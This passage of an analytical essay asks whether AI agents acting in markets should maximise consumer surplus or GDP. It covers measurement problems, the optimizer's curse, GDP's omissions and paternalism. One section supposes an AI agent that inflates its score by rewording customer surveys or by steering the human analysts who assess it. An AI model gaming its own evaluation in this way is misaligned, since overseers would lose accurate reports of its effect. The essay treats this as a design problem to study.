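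This seems right, and it changes what someone who gives an agent a surplus goal has to show, because surplus is a proxy for benefit and its accuracy varies between markets. Posner can appeal to consent in ordinary sales, where Derek would have to agree and would get his $2, but not in the TikTok case, where the students agreed to use the app but nobody asked them whether it should spread across the campus. By 1990, in *The Problems of Jurisprudence*, Posner himself held that the best argument for wealth maximisation was practical rather than moral.

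Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that people who have long been deprived often stop wanting what they can't have. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, though widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

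Economists call wants that have shrunk in this way adapted preferences. This problem is separate from poverty, and neither money nor welfare weights fully solve it. A woman who does not think of herself as ill might offer only $2 for a $50 treatment even if she had plenty of cash, and a welfare weight of 4 would count that offer as only $8. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well nourished or can read, instead of what they want. An agent could observe some of these things, but somebody would have to decide which ones to count, and the woman might disagree with the choice.

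### Who corrects the correction

Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and an agent could do it on a scale that no government has tried. This can go wrong even when the estimate is accurate, because the 11 cents for sugary drinks is an average. Suppose two shoppers would each pay $1.05 for the $1.00 can, but one has no internality and the other has an internality of 22 cents. An agent that applied the average to both would refuse to buy for either. It would save the second shopper 17 cents but deprive the first of a 5-cent gain.

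A person who badly wants the drink would still be free to buy it with a tax of 11 cents, but an agent that refuses to order it doesn't give him that option. Some people object even to the tax. *Preferences over sin taxes* (2022) found that concerns about paternalism were common and helped to explain low support for taxing sugary drinks. Explaining the idea of a corrective tax raised support significantly, so the low support was partly due to unfamiliarity.

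The least objectionable corrections are the ones people choose for themselves. A shopper can tell her agent not to order takeaways after ten at night, and to wait a day before accepting any change to that rule. When the agent refuses her at eleven, it is following her own instruction. Such rules work fairly well for problems of self-control but do little about ignorance. They also don't protect her from a seller who has already changed what she wants, because she will write the new want into her instructions.

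Anything beyond this requires someone to judge what benefits people. If the judge is the agent or the company that runs it, a surplus goal no longer constrains either of them, because an agent that can replace what customers would pay with its own view of what is good for them can report a gain on any sale. No direct measure of well-being settles the matter either, since, as Bernheim argues, attempts to build one run into serious conceptual difficulties of their own.

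The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* proposes an AI intermediary that would interview a group of buyers about what they hoped to get, negotiate for them as a group, and pay suppliers according to the results. A garage, for example, would earn more if the car still ran well two years later. The institute planned a first trial with 200 people, in which organisers of social events would be paid according to how much the events added to participants' lives.

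Car repair suits this scheme because whether a car works is easy to check. Other services are harder to assess. For example, a gym paid according to its members' health would earn the most by recruiting people who were already fit. The institute suggests keeping the intermediaries honest by making them audited non-profits with open methods and having several compete for users in each market. The audits would help, but competition may not, because people who choose badly among products can also choose badly among intermediaries. An intermediary that told all its users they were flourishing might attract many people. Even so, an intermediary that earns nothing from the sale is clearly better than one that does.

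### Interests that never become demand

Corrections of this kind adjust what a buyer would pay, but some of those affected by a market can't pay anything. A refugee with no money has a willingness to pay of zero, however much she needs a tent, so multiplying it by any welfare weight still gives zero.

An animal's welfare affects surplus only through the people who care about it. Suppose cage-free eggs cost 80 cents a dozen more to produce, and shoppers would pay 50 cents more for them. An agent maximising surplus buys the eggs from caged hens, because that yields 30 cents more surplus per dozen. A hen lays about 25 dozen eggs a year, so keeping her out of a cage would cost $20, and shoppers would pay $12.50 of that. If a year outside the cage is worth more than the remaining $7.50 to the hen, the agent has made the wrong choice, but surplus leaves out that benefit because she can't bid for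 it. Perrier makes the general point that whether an outcome is efficient can depend on whose welfare is counted.

People who are not yet born have slightly better representation, because owners sometimes save things to sell later, but this doesn't extend very far. Suppose a farmer can sell a barrel of groundwater for $1 today, and it would be worth $5 to whoever farms there in 75 years. At 3% interest, that $5 is worth 54 cents now, so he sells. An agent could add a shadow price for the future farmer, as it would for pollution. But someone alive today would have to choose that price, and nobody in the market would have a reason to complain if it were too low.

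## Measuring surplus

An agent's records don't show how much buyers benefit from what they buy. The records include the price and quantity of each sale, but not the most the buyer would have paid. Economists estimate the benefit mainly by observing how many people stop buying when the price rises, or by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the product.

### What people do when the price changes

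A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price. Suppose 100 people open a ride-hailing app, and 60 would order a ride at $10, 54 at $12, 48 at $15 and 40 at $20. Six people would pay $10 but not $12, so at a fare of $10 each of them gains less than $2. Consumer surplus at that fare is the total gain of all 60 riders.

Surplus is hard to measure because prices rarely change on their own. Fares go up on rainy evenings, when people also want rides more, so a simple comparison could suggest that higher fares attract customers. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by using the rounding in Uber's surge pricing, which multiplies the normal fare at busy times. Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) explains that Uber rounded a calculated multiplier of 1.249 to 1.2 and one of 1.251 to 1.3. Riders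 on either side of the cut-off faced almost identical conditions but different fares, so the fare explains any difference in how often they ordered.

Cohen and colleagues used almost 50 million observations to estimate that UberX, Uber's basic service, created $2.9 billion of consumer surplus in four American cities in 2015. That is about $1.60 for every dollar riders spent. They extended the result to the whole country and estimated a surplus of $6.8 billion. Two of the five researchers worked at Uber, according to UChicago News.

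An estimate like this needs an assumption about how much people would pay above the highest fare in the data. In the example, 40 people still order at $20, and the observed orders don't show how much more they would pay. If their limits average $25, the 60 riders who order at $10 gain about $690 in total, or $1.15 per dollar spent. If the limits average $40, they gain about $1,290, or $2.15 per dollar.

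Surges are also temporary. A rider can wait ten minutes for one to end, which makes her look more sensitive to price than she would be to a permanent increase. But a permanent increase would give her time to buy a bicycle, so the bias could go either way. According to Marginal Revolution, the method also leaves out the value of knowing that a ride is available, even on days when one doesn't need it.

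The result also depends on what riders would do without the service. Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, modelled how New Yorkers choose between Uber, Lyft, taxis and public transport. They estimated that riders gain 72 cents of surplus per dollar spent on Uber and Lyft. The studies cover different places and services, so method may not explain the whole gap between their estimates. On a $20 ride, the rider's surplus would be $14.40 by Lam and Liu's estimate and $32 by the other. If the ride caused $20 of congestion and pollution, an agent would count it as a loss using Lam and Liu's estimate and a gain using the other, leaving aside what Uber and the driver earn.

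### Asking people to go without

Free products have no price to vary, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured the value of such products by offering people money to give them up. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), they asked Facebook users whether they would leave the site for a month in return for a given sum, and carried out the choices of a random 1 in 200. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

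For other products the offers were hypothetical. The median respondent wanted $17,530 to go a year without search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps. The medians for the eight kinds of product tested add up to about $32,000, close to a typical American adult's annual income at the time. The amount people can ask for to give something up isn't limited by how much money they have, unlike the amount they can pay to keep it.

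Brynjolfsson, Collis and others have since built these estimates into GDP-B (B for "benefits"), an extended version of GDP that adds the surplus from new and free goods, most of which GDP omits. They calculated that counting Facebook alone would have raised measured American growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year.

The same group applies the method to AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). Each respondent considered one random offer between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a month. The answers measure surplus directly, because someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it. A subscriber who values a tool at $50 a month and pays $20 for it would need $30 to give it up for a month.

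In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to give up generative AI for a month, up from $98 the previous July. Across 115 million American users, this comes to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a newer survey that puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate from Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, when the main providers earned roughly $7 billion from these tools in the United States.

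Most of that surplus belongs to a minority. The median user in March 2026 wanted only $11.48 a month. The average is much higher because some people wanted hundreds of dollars, and 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap the amounts at $500, which they describe as conservative, but the choice of cap largely determines the total. Their published mean and median are enough to reconstruct the curve they fitted. On that curve, a cap of $1,000 would raise the total from $172 billion to about $280 billion, and with no cap the total would be infinite. The curve probably exaggerates the top end, since it implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, when only 12% did.

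The offers were also hypothetical, unlike those made to Facebook users, and they covered all AI tools at once, of which the average respondent uses 2.6. Someone who would demand $100 to give up every tool might give up one for almost nothing, because she could switch to another. An AI company that claimed a share of the $172 billion in proportion to its users would therefore overstate its marginal contribution.

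### What people would pay and what they would accept

Economists have two exact measures of what a change is worth to someone. The compensating variation is the sum that, taken away after the change, leaves her as well off as she was before it. The equivalent variation is the sum that would make her equally well off if she received it instead of the change. Writing u for her wellbeing and m for her income,

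u(with the change, m − compensating variation) = u(without it, m)

u(with the change, m) = u(without it, m + equivalent variation)

For something a person doesn't yet have, the compensating variation is the most she would pay to get it, and the equivalent variation is the least she would accept to go without it. For a loss, the compensating variation is the least she would accept to bear it, and the equivalent variation is the most she would pay to avoid it. Suppose a treatment for back pain is as good for a patient as a 25% rise in whatever income she has, and she earns $40,000. She would pay up to $8,000 for it, because $32,000 with the treatment is as good as $40,000 without it. She would need at least $10,000 to forgo it, because $40,000 with the treatment is as good as $50,000 without it.

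Consumer surplus lies between what a person would pay to keep a good and what she would accept to give it up. By Willig's rule of thumb, it is a good approximation to both if the estimated error is below about 5%. For an AI user who earns $4,000 a month, whose demand rises in line with income, and who wants $124.50 to give up AI tools, the error is about 1.6%. The theory therefore predicts that she would pay about $121 to keep them.

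In practice, the gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay to get it is much wider. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave mugs to half of 44 students and let them trade. If owning a mug didn't change what it was worth to someone, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (2002), John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that people asked, on average, for about seven times what they would pay, and about three times for ordinary goods.

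Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar experimental procedures, since Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) eliminated it for mugs by giving people practice and anonymity. But an agent still has to use one measure or the other. If the threefold ratio applied to AI tools, the $172 billion would fall to about $57 billion.

### Why people have reason to misreport

A survey respondent has little to gain by lying, but a buyer in a negotiation can lie to get a lower price. Suppose the buyer and seller in the $70 sale each tell an organiser what the item is worth to them, and the organiser sets the price halfway between the two figures. If the buyer honestly reports $100 and the seller $40, the price is $70. If the buyer reports $60 instead, the price falls to $50 and she gains $20.

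Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no set of rules fully solves this. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know their own figure and only the range of possible figures for the other. The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. No rules can then meet all four of these conditions:

1. The two trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, and never otherwise.
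2. Each does best by reporting honestly if the other does.
3. Neither expects to lose by taking part.
4. Nobody else has to put in money.

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, because any way of bargaining can be restated as rules under which people report their values honestly and the organiser adjusts those reports as they would have done themselves.

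Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Both submit an offer, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If the buyer bids $1 less or the seller asks $1 more, that side gets a price 50 cents better when a trade happens, but a trade becomes less likely. The two effects balance if the buyer bids two-thirds of her value plus $8.33 and the seller asks two-thirds of his cost plus $25.

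| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Bid | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 | $75 | $51.67 | They trade at $63.33 |
| $80 | $50 | $61.67 | $58.33 | They trade at $60 |
| $70 | $50 | $55 | $58.33 | No trade, $20 lost |

In this example, a buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% of all pairs trade. The missed trades are the less valuable ones, so the pairs still realise 84% of the possible surplus on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no trading rules can achieve a higher average surplus in this example without outside money.

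Two agents that both pursued total surplus could report honestly and make every worthwhile trade. But the agents get their figures from their principals. If a seller knows that his agent will accept any price above his stated cost, he has a reason to overstate that cost. The misreporting would then occur in his instructions to the agent instead of in the negotiation.

More competition reduces the loss, because a trader who shades too much loses the sale to someone else. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading systems from floor traders to AI agents, concludes that the impossibility results persist under better technology and only their cost changes.

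Showing agents each other's exact values and costs can reduce the surplus they realise. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this in small auctions where three buyers and three sellers each made one offer. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the available surplus when they knew only how the traders on each side ranked, and 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. For Grok 4.7 the figure fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Full information led agents to hold out for better prices, and trades fell through. But when two Claude Sonnet 5 agents negotiated to exchange goods, knowing exact values raised their share of the possible gains from 72% to 86%.

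Researchers can calculate these percentages only because they assigned the values themselves. An outsider who saw only the prices could easily misjudge the surplus. In an experiment reported in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded for five rounds in a market where supply matched demand at $2.00, and each agent knew only its own limit. In the first round, GPT-5.4 agents traded at an average price of exactly $2.00 but realised only 47% of the available surplus. They made 2.6 trades on average, when six would have been best.

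### What an agent can learn from a short chat

Even a principal who wants to be honest with her agent may not tell it enough about her preferences. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check what the agents had learned. An agent and its principal agreed on which of two books from that list was better 61% of the time.

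Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents got about 27 of them right, or 60%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get 22 or 23 right. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their principals. When Anthropic re-ran the markets with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

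The earlier Project Deal had a similar problem. Anthropic reports that the interviews lasted less than ten minutes and that one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had worked out his taste in snowboards correctly, but it lacked the information that he already owned that one, which determined how much a second was worth to him.

### Choosing the highest estimate

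Errors that would cancel out in an average do not cancel out when an agent picks the best-looking option. Suppose ten deals would each create exactly $60 of surplus. The agent's estimates are right on average, but they have random errors with a standard deviation of $20. (With errors that follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the estimates are within $20 of the truth.) The agent chooses the deal with the highest estimate, which is probably the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, the highest of ten estimates is about 1.5 standard deviations too high, so the agent expects $91 and gets $60. The more deals it compares, the worse this gets:

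| Deals compared | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Expected surplus | True surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | $71 | $60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $91 | $60 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $110 | $60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $125 | $60 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. The agent loses nothing by it when all the deals are equally good. But if the agent could instead renew a contract that reliably creates $75, it would choose the deal that seems to be worth $91 and create $15 less value. The same bias makes an agent favor the options it knows least about, since the estimates with the largest errors are the most likely to rank highest.

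The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for deals of its kind:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

where k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true values in this market typically vary by $10 around an average of $60, and errors by $20, then k = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. An estimate of $91 becomes about $66, and the agent renews the $75 contract.

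This works if the agent knows how large its errors are, which is hardest when the errors are rare and large. Suppose one online listing in 1,000 contains a mistake that adds $10,000 to its apparent surplus. A person who compares ten listings has about a 1% chance of seeing one. An agent that compares 10,000 will almost certainly see one and choose that listing. Searching more widely is one of the main advantages of using an agent, but it also makes the agent more likely to choose a listing because its surplus was measured wrongly.

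### When the agent can influence the measure

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but an agent that can affect how people measure its results has a reason to create errors in its favour. Suppose an hour spent improving a product adds $5 to the value each customer gets from it, while an hour spent rewording the customer survey adds $8 to the value each customer reports. An agent scored on the survey would spend all its time on the wording. Collecting more answers would reduce random error but not this bias, because every answer would contain it.

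Having human experts measure surplus may not prevent this if they also work with AI agents. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with the coding agent Claude Code. When the analysts had to make a judgement, the agent favoured an option that the researchers had assigned to it at random, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Estimating surplus involves many similar judgements, including where to cap the answers and whether to use what people would pay or what they would accept. Either of these can change the total severalfold. If the agent being assessed also helps the assessors, it could raise its score without anyone reporting a false number.

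An agent can be scored only after its sales pitch has worn off and customers have used the product. This helps against some kinds of manipulation, but it also delays correction. If an agent closes 1,000 deals a day and the first results arrive after 90 days, it will have closed 90,000 deals before anyone can tell that something is wrong. A longer wait also makes it harder to separate the effect of the purchase from everything else that has happened to the customer.

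Auditors can check costs against invoices and deliveries, but no document shows what an item is worth to the buyer. An auditor can measure this with a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Three months after the sale, the auditor picks one buyer in 200 and asks for the lowest sum she would take to hand the item back. The auditor then draws a price at random. If the price is higher than her sum, she returns the item and receives that price. Otherwise she keeps the item. As in a second-price auction, she can't gain by lying, because her answer affects whether she sells but not the price. Her surplus is the sum she named minus what she originally paid. This measures the item's worth by what she would accept for it, which tends to be higher than what she would pay.

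This doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because the auditor supplies money from outside. The subsidy is affordable because only a few buyers take part, and the agent can't give them special treatment if it doesn't know who they will be. But with so few audits, deterring lies by punishing each one would take very large penalties. An agent that gained $30 of credit from each overstatement would need to lose more than $6,000 each time an auditor caught it, and an honest mistake could then ruin its score. It is safer to calculate the agent's average overstatement on the audited sales and deduct that amount from its credit for every sale.

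Auditors can sometimes do without individual checks. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) studies markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. An institution compares the sellers' reports with a certified summary of the whole market. For example, if inspectors have established that four of ten sellers have high-quality goods and five claim to, at least one seller is lying. Honest reporting can be stable if any lie by a single participant would change the total. The certified figure has to come from information outside the reports. A simple count would also miss two sellers who lied in opposite directions.

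Even with honest answers, measuring the surplus an agent creates requires estimating what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to switch the agent off for a random group of customers and compare their surplus with everyone else's. If surplus typically varies by $50 between customers, 200 customers in each group are barely enough to detect a $10 difference. Detecting a $1 difference would take about 20,000 in each group, and many of the sales that agents handle probably don't create much more than $1 of surplus.

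## GDP and value added as substitutes for welfare

Measuring surplus takes surveys, audits or large trials. Recorded output is a tempting substitute because a firm's sales and purchases are already in its accounts, and statisticians already combine such figures for whole countries. Someone could score an agent on its firm's value added, or on the agent's effect on GDP, without surveying buyers.

### How statisticians build GDP

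The international rulebook for these statistics is the System of National Accounts, or SNA. It defines GDP as

GDP = value added of all producers + taxes on products − subsidies on products

In the $70 sale, the supplier of materials adds $15 of value and the seller adds $55. These amounts sum to $70, the price the final buyer pays, so the materials are counted only once. Statisticians can reach the same total by adding up final spending or incomes, but none of these methods uses the $100 the buyer was willing to pay. If the seller's agent talks the price up to $95, GDP at current prices rises by $25, but total surplus stays at $60. Official growth figures adjust for price changes, but a single firm's accounts do not.

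The people who compile GDP routinely advise against treating it as a direct measure of well-being, according to the United Nations' *Chapter 1*, a draft introduction to the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts. They designed the accounts to track markets, jobs and inflation, and some omissions follow from that purpose. The accounts leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare within a family, partly because including such large non-monetary flows would obscure what is happening in markets. Including them would also mean counting everyone who does this work as self-employed, which would make unemployment almost impossible by definition.

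These are sensible rules for a central bank, but they would give an agent strange incentives:

| Event | Recorded output | Gain or loss to people |
|---|---|---|
| Two parents stop minding their own children and pay each other $400 a week to mind the other's | +$800 | About $0 |
| A worker gives up $300 of overtime for free time worth $400 to her | −$300 | +$100 |
| A vandal breaks a window and the family pays $200 to replace it | +$200 | −$200 |
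| A volunteer writes an encyclopaedia article worth $500 to its readers | $0 | +$500, less the value of her time |

How GDP counts a repair also depends on who pays for it and who does the work. If a family pays a garage $1,000 to mend its car, GDP includes the $1,000. If a taxi firm pays for the same repair, GDP does not change, because the garage's value added rises and the taxi firm's falls by the same amount. If the owner mends the car himself, GDP includes only the parts. GDP is also the same whether the income it measures goes to one person or to a million.

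### A free service that lowers GDP

Free products are a particular problem for judging AI. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, the SNA's draft chapter on digital products, explains that statisticians value a commercial firm's output at its price, which is zero for a free product. They still count the firm's activity indirectly. If advertising funds the service, the cost of the service is included in the price of the advertised goods, and if a premium version funds it, the cost is included in the price of that version. But this measures only what it costs to fund the service, which can be far less than its worth to users.

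Suppose a customer pays a tutoring firm $200 a year for lessons worth $260 to her, and the tutors' time costs $150. A free AI service then replaces the firm and teaches equally well. It costs $10 a year in staff time, which advertisers pay for. The tutors' remaining $140 worth of time produces $140 of output in other jobs.

| Per customer | Paid tutors | Free AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lessons | $260 | $260 |
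| Cost of supplying them | $150 | $10 |
| Recorded output from tutoring | $200 | $10 |
| Recorded output from the released time | $0 | $140 |
| Total recorded output | $200 | $150 |
| Total surplus from tutoring | $110 | $250 |

GDP falls by $50 while surplus rises by $140. The $50 was the old firm's profit, and the customer now keeps it as a saving, which the national accounts don't record. Adjusting for falling prices could in principle correct this, but price indices generally leave out free products. If the tutors found no other work, GDP would fall by $190, and the gain in surplus would disappear too unless the tutors valued their free time.

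An agent scored on GDP would therefore keep the paid tutors, or charge $200 for the AI service. GDP-B, which adds the surplus from free goods, would avoid this mistake, but it would require the surveys that recorded output was supposed to replace.

### From Kuznets to the 2025 accounts

Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official estimates of American national income, told the Senate in 1934 that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He also pointed out that such figures ignore how hard and unpleasant the work behind the income is. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, repeats his statement about welfare in its opening pages.

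William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to measure the difference between output and welfare in *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972). They started from consumption, added the value of leisure and unpaid work, and subtracted the drawbacks of city life and spending made only out of necessity, such as on commuting and police. Their measure still grew between 1929 and 1965, but by about 1.1% a year per person, compared with 1.7% for net national product. The result depended heavily on whether they assumed that an hour of leisure becomes more valuable as technology improves, which no market price shows.

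In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to shift emphasis from production to well-being. It noted that traffic jams can raise GDP by making drivers burn more petrol. It was also wary of replacing GDP with another single number, which it compared to a dial that combined a car's speed with its remaining fuel and so didn't help the driver.

One of the commission's more modest suggestions was to use net measures. Net domestic product is GDP minus the wear on buildings, machines and software and, under the new rules, minus the depletion of natural resources. *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy* (Klyuev and Tebrake) says it is typically 10% to 25% below GDP. The difference matters for AI because its chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. A company that spends $100 million a year only to replace old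 chips adds that amount to GDP through investment, but its net investment is zero.

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts on 5 March 2025 (IMF, 2025), and countries have until about 2030 to implement it. The new edition counts the depletion of an ore deposit as a cost of production. Under the previous edition, a country that sold its ore recorded the income but not this cost. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), which oversees the standard, recommended calling growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth. It wanted countries to publish the figure alongside GDP, although one version of a United Nations guidance note had described replacing GDP as the obvious first step.

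Net product still leaves out leisure, housework and inequality. In May 2026, the UN expert group responded to such gaps with a dashboard of 31 indicators, including healthy life expectancy, loneliness, greenhouse gas emissions and the wealth share of the richest 1%. The group calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone, but its members could not agree on a headline number to summarise the dashboard.

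They described two candidates. The first adjusts household income per person for inequality, relative to a fixed reference level. One simple way to do this uses the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything:

adjusted income = average income × (1 − Gini) / (1 − reference Gini)

With a reference Gini of 0.35, an average income of $40,000 becomes about $43,100 in a country with a Gini of 0.30, and about $33,800 in one with a Gini of 0.45. The second candidate also lowers the score when health, environmental quality or other outcomes fall short of a benchmark. These reductions require weights that reflect people's preferences, which nobody has estimated yet for most outcomes.

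Governments are also divided. Some want no headline number, some want a few and others a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed on 10 November 2026, with the goal of a General Assembly resolution.

A dashboard of indicators suits a government, which can debate what to do when health improves and inequality worsens, but an agent choosing between two suppliers needs that trade-off settled in advance. Several of the indicators also lag events by two to four years, and no single purchase would noticeably change any of them.

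### When output does track welfare

Martin Weitzman gave the best theoretical defence of net product in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (1976). It seems odd to count investment as welfare, since nobody eats a machine. Weitzman showed that, under certain conditions,

consumption + value of net investment = r × present value of all future consumption

where r is the interest rate. Net product is therefore the constant amount of consumption that would be worth as much as the path the economy is actually on.

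For example, suppose a community owns $1,000 of capital that earns $50 a year, or 5%, after depreciation. It consumes $30 and invests $20, so its capital and consumption both grow by 2% a year. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of that growing consumption is $30 / (0.05 − 0.02) = $1,000, the same as the present value of consuming its net product of $50 every year forever. Suppose another community sells $80 of ore a year from a deposit, and the value of the deposit falls by $30. Its GDP is $80, but its net product is also $50.

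The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Markets must correctly price every kind of capital, including clean air. Accounts of pollution damage by industry are needed because markets don't do this. Consumption must include everything people care about, so leisure needs a price. The theorem also adds up consumption regardless of who gets it. Finally, technology must not improve simply because time passes. If it does, net product understates how well off people will be, and rapid progress in AI would widen the gap.

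Charles Jones and Peter Klenow tested the connection empirically. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into one measure of welfare. They imagine a person who will live a randomly chosen life in some country, and ask what share of American consumption would make a random American life equally attractive. In simplified form,

welfare = life expectancy × (b + log of average consumption + value of leisure − σ²/2)

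The constant b reflects the value of being alive at all, and σ² measures inequality as the variance of the logarithm of consumption. A country with average consumption of $30,000 and a σ of 0.5 scores the same on this measure as one where everyone consumes about $26,500. If σ is 0.7, the equivalent is about $23,500.

Across countries, the correlation between this welfare measure and GDP per person is 0.98. Yet in the 13 countries with the most detailed data, the typical gap between the two is around 35%. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* gives the example of France, where average consumption is 60% of the American level but welfare is about 92%. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each raise France's relative welfare by about 15%. In South Africa, average income is about 16% of the American level but welfare is about 7%, largely because people there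 die younger and consumption is very unequal.

Both findings can be true because the richest countries in the data have many times the income of the poorest, so an error of 35% barely affects the correlation. The correlation is a good reason to expect people in a country with ten times the income to live better. It is a weaker guide to choices that change income by a few per cent, and almost all of an agent's choices change it by less than that.

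### What happens when an agent aims at output

The correlation between GDP and welfare in past data also depends on how countries produced their output. Rich countries tend to have good schools, clean water and reliable courts, which improve people's lives directly as well as raising production. An agent that raised production without them would not necessarily raise welfare. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

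Suppose an agent schedules shifts for workers who each produce $25 an hour. The first hours of free time they give up matter little to them, and later ones matter more.

| Hours a week | Output | Value of free time given up | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | $500 | $125 | $375 |
| 40 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 60 | $1,500 | $1,125 | $375 |
| 80 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

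If nobody in the past worked more than 40 hours, the data show output and benefit rising together. An agent that maximised output would raise hours to 80, if it could get the workers to agree, and eliminate the entire benefit. Correcting the estimates, which is the remedy for the optimizer's curse, would not help because every output figure in the table is already exact.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They consider an objective that omits some of the things people care about, where all of those things compete for the same limited resources. Under fairly broad conditions, optimizing this objective helps at first, but optimizing it far enough diverts so many resources from the omitted things that people end up worse off.

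Human managers with output targets cause similar problems, but they face limits that an agent may not. A manager would struggle to persuade a million families to pay one another for childcare. Agents that already handle those families' budgets could propose the swap to all of them in a day, and recorded output would rise by $400 a week for each family that accepted.

### Output as a yardstick for AI

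The AI industry already describes its goals in terms of recorded output. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In practice, work tends to count as economically valuable when someone pays for it. Paid childcare and lobbying therefore qualify more easily than a father's unpaid care for his children.

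OpenAI built a test on the same idea in September 2025. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half the tasks. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

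GDPval uses GDP to choose which jobs to test but not to score the work, so a model can't improve its score by raising output at people's expense. GDPval is a reasonable measure of what AI can do, and is misleading only if someone reads a high score as a measure of benefit. An excellent sales brochure earns the same credit whether it informs buyers or takes customers from a better rival.

Growth projections are more open to that reading. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, agents replace human workers and researchers and can copy themselves. GDP grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the agent scenario, and by 2045 it is three to four times as large as in the tool scenario. The median difference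 in growth is lower, at 2.6 points. An extra 3.8 points a year for 20 years would only about double GDP relative to the tool scenario, so a minority of simulations with explosive growth probably accounts for much of the larger gap.

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the problem of making agents safe, leaves out who receives the gains, and says the report doesn't decide which future is better. But the report does estimate that, to justify giving up agents, the benefits outside the model, such as safety, stability or a fairer distribution, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual GDP. This comparison treats a dollar of GDP as a dollar of benefit. But one of the strongest predictors of faster growth in the simulations is the share of output that goes into computing power, which people can't consume. Comparing consumption instead of GDP could therefore give quite different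 results, at least in the early years.

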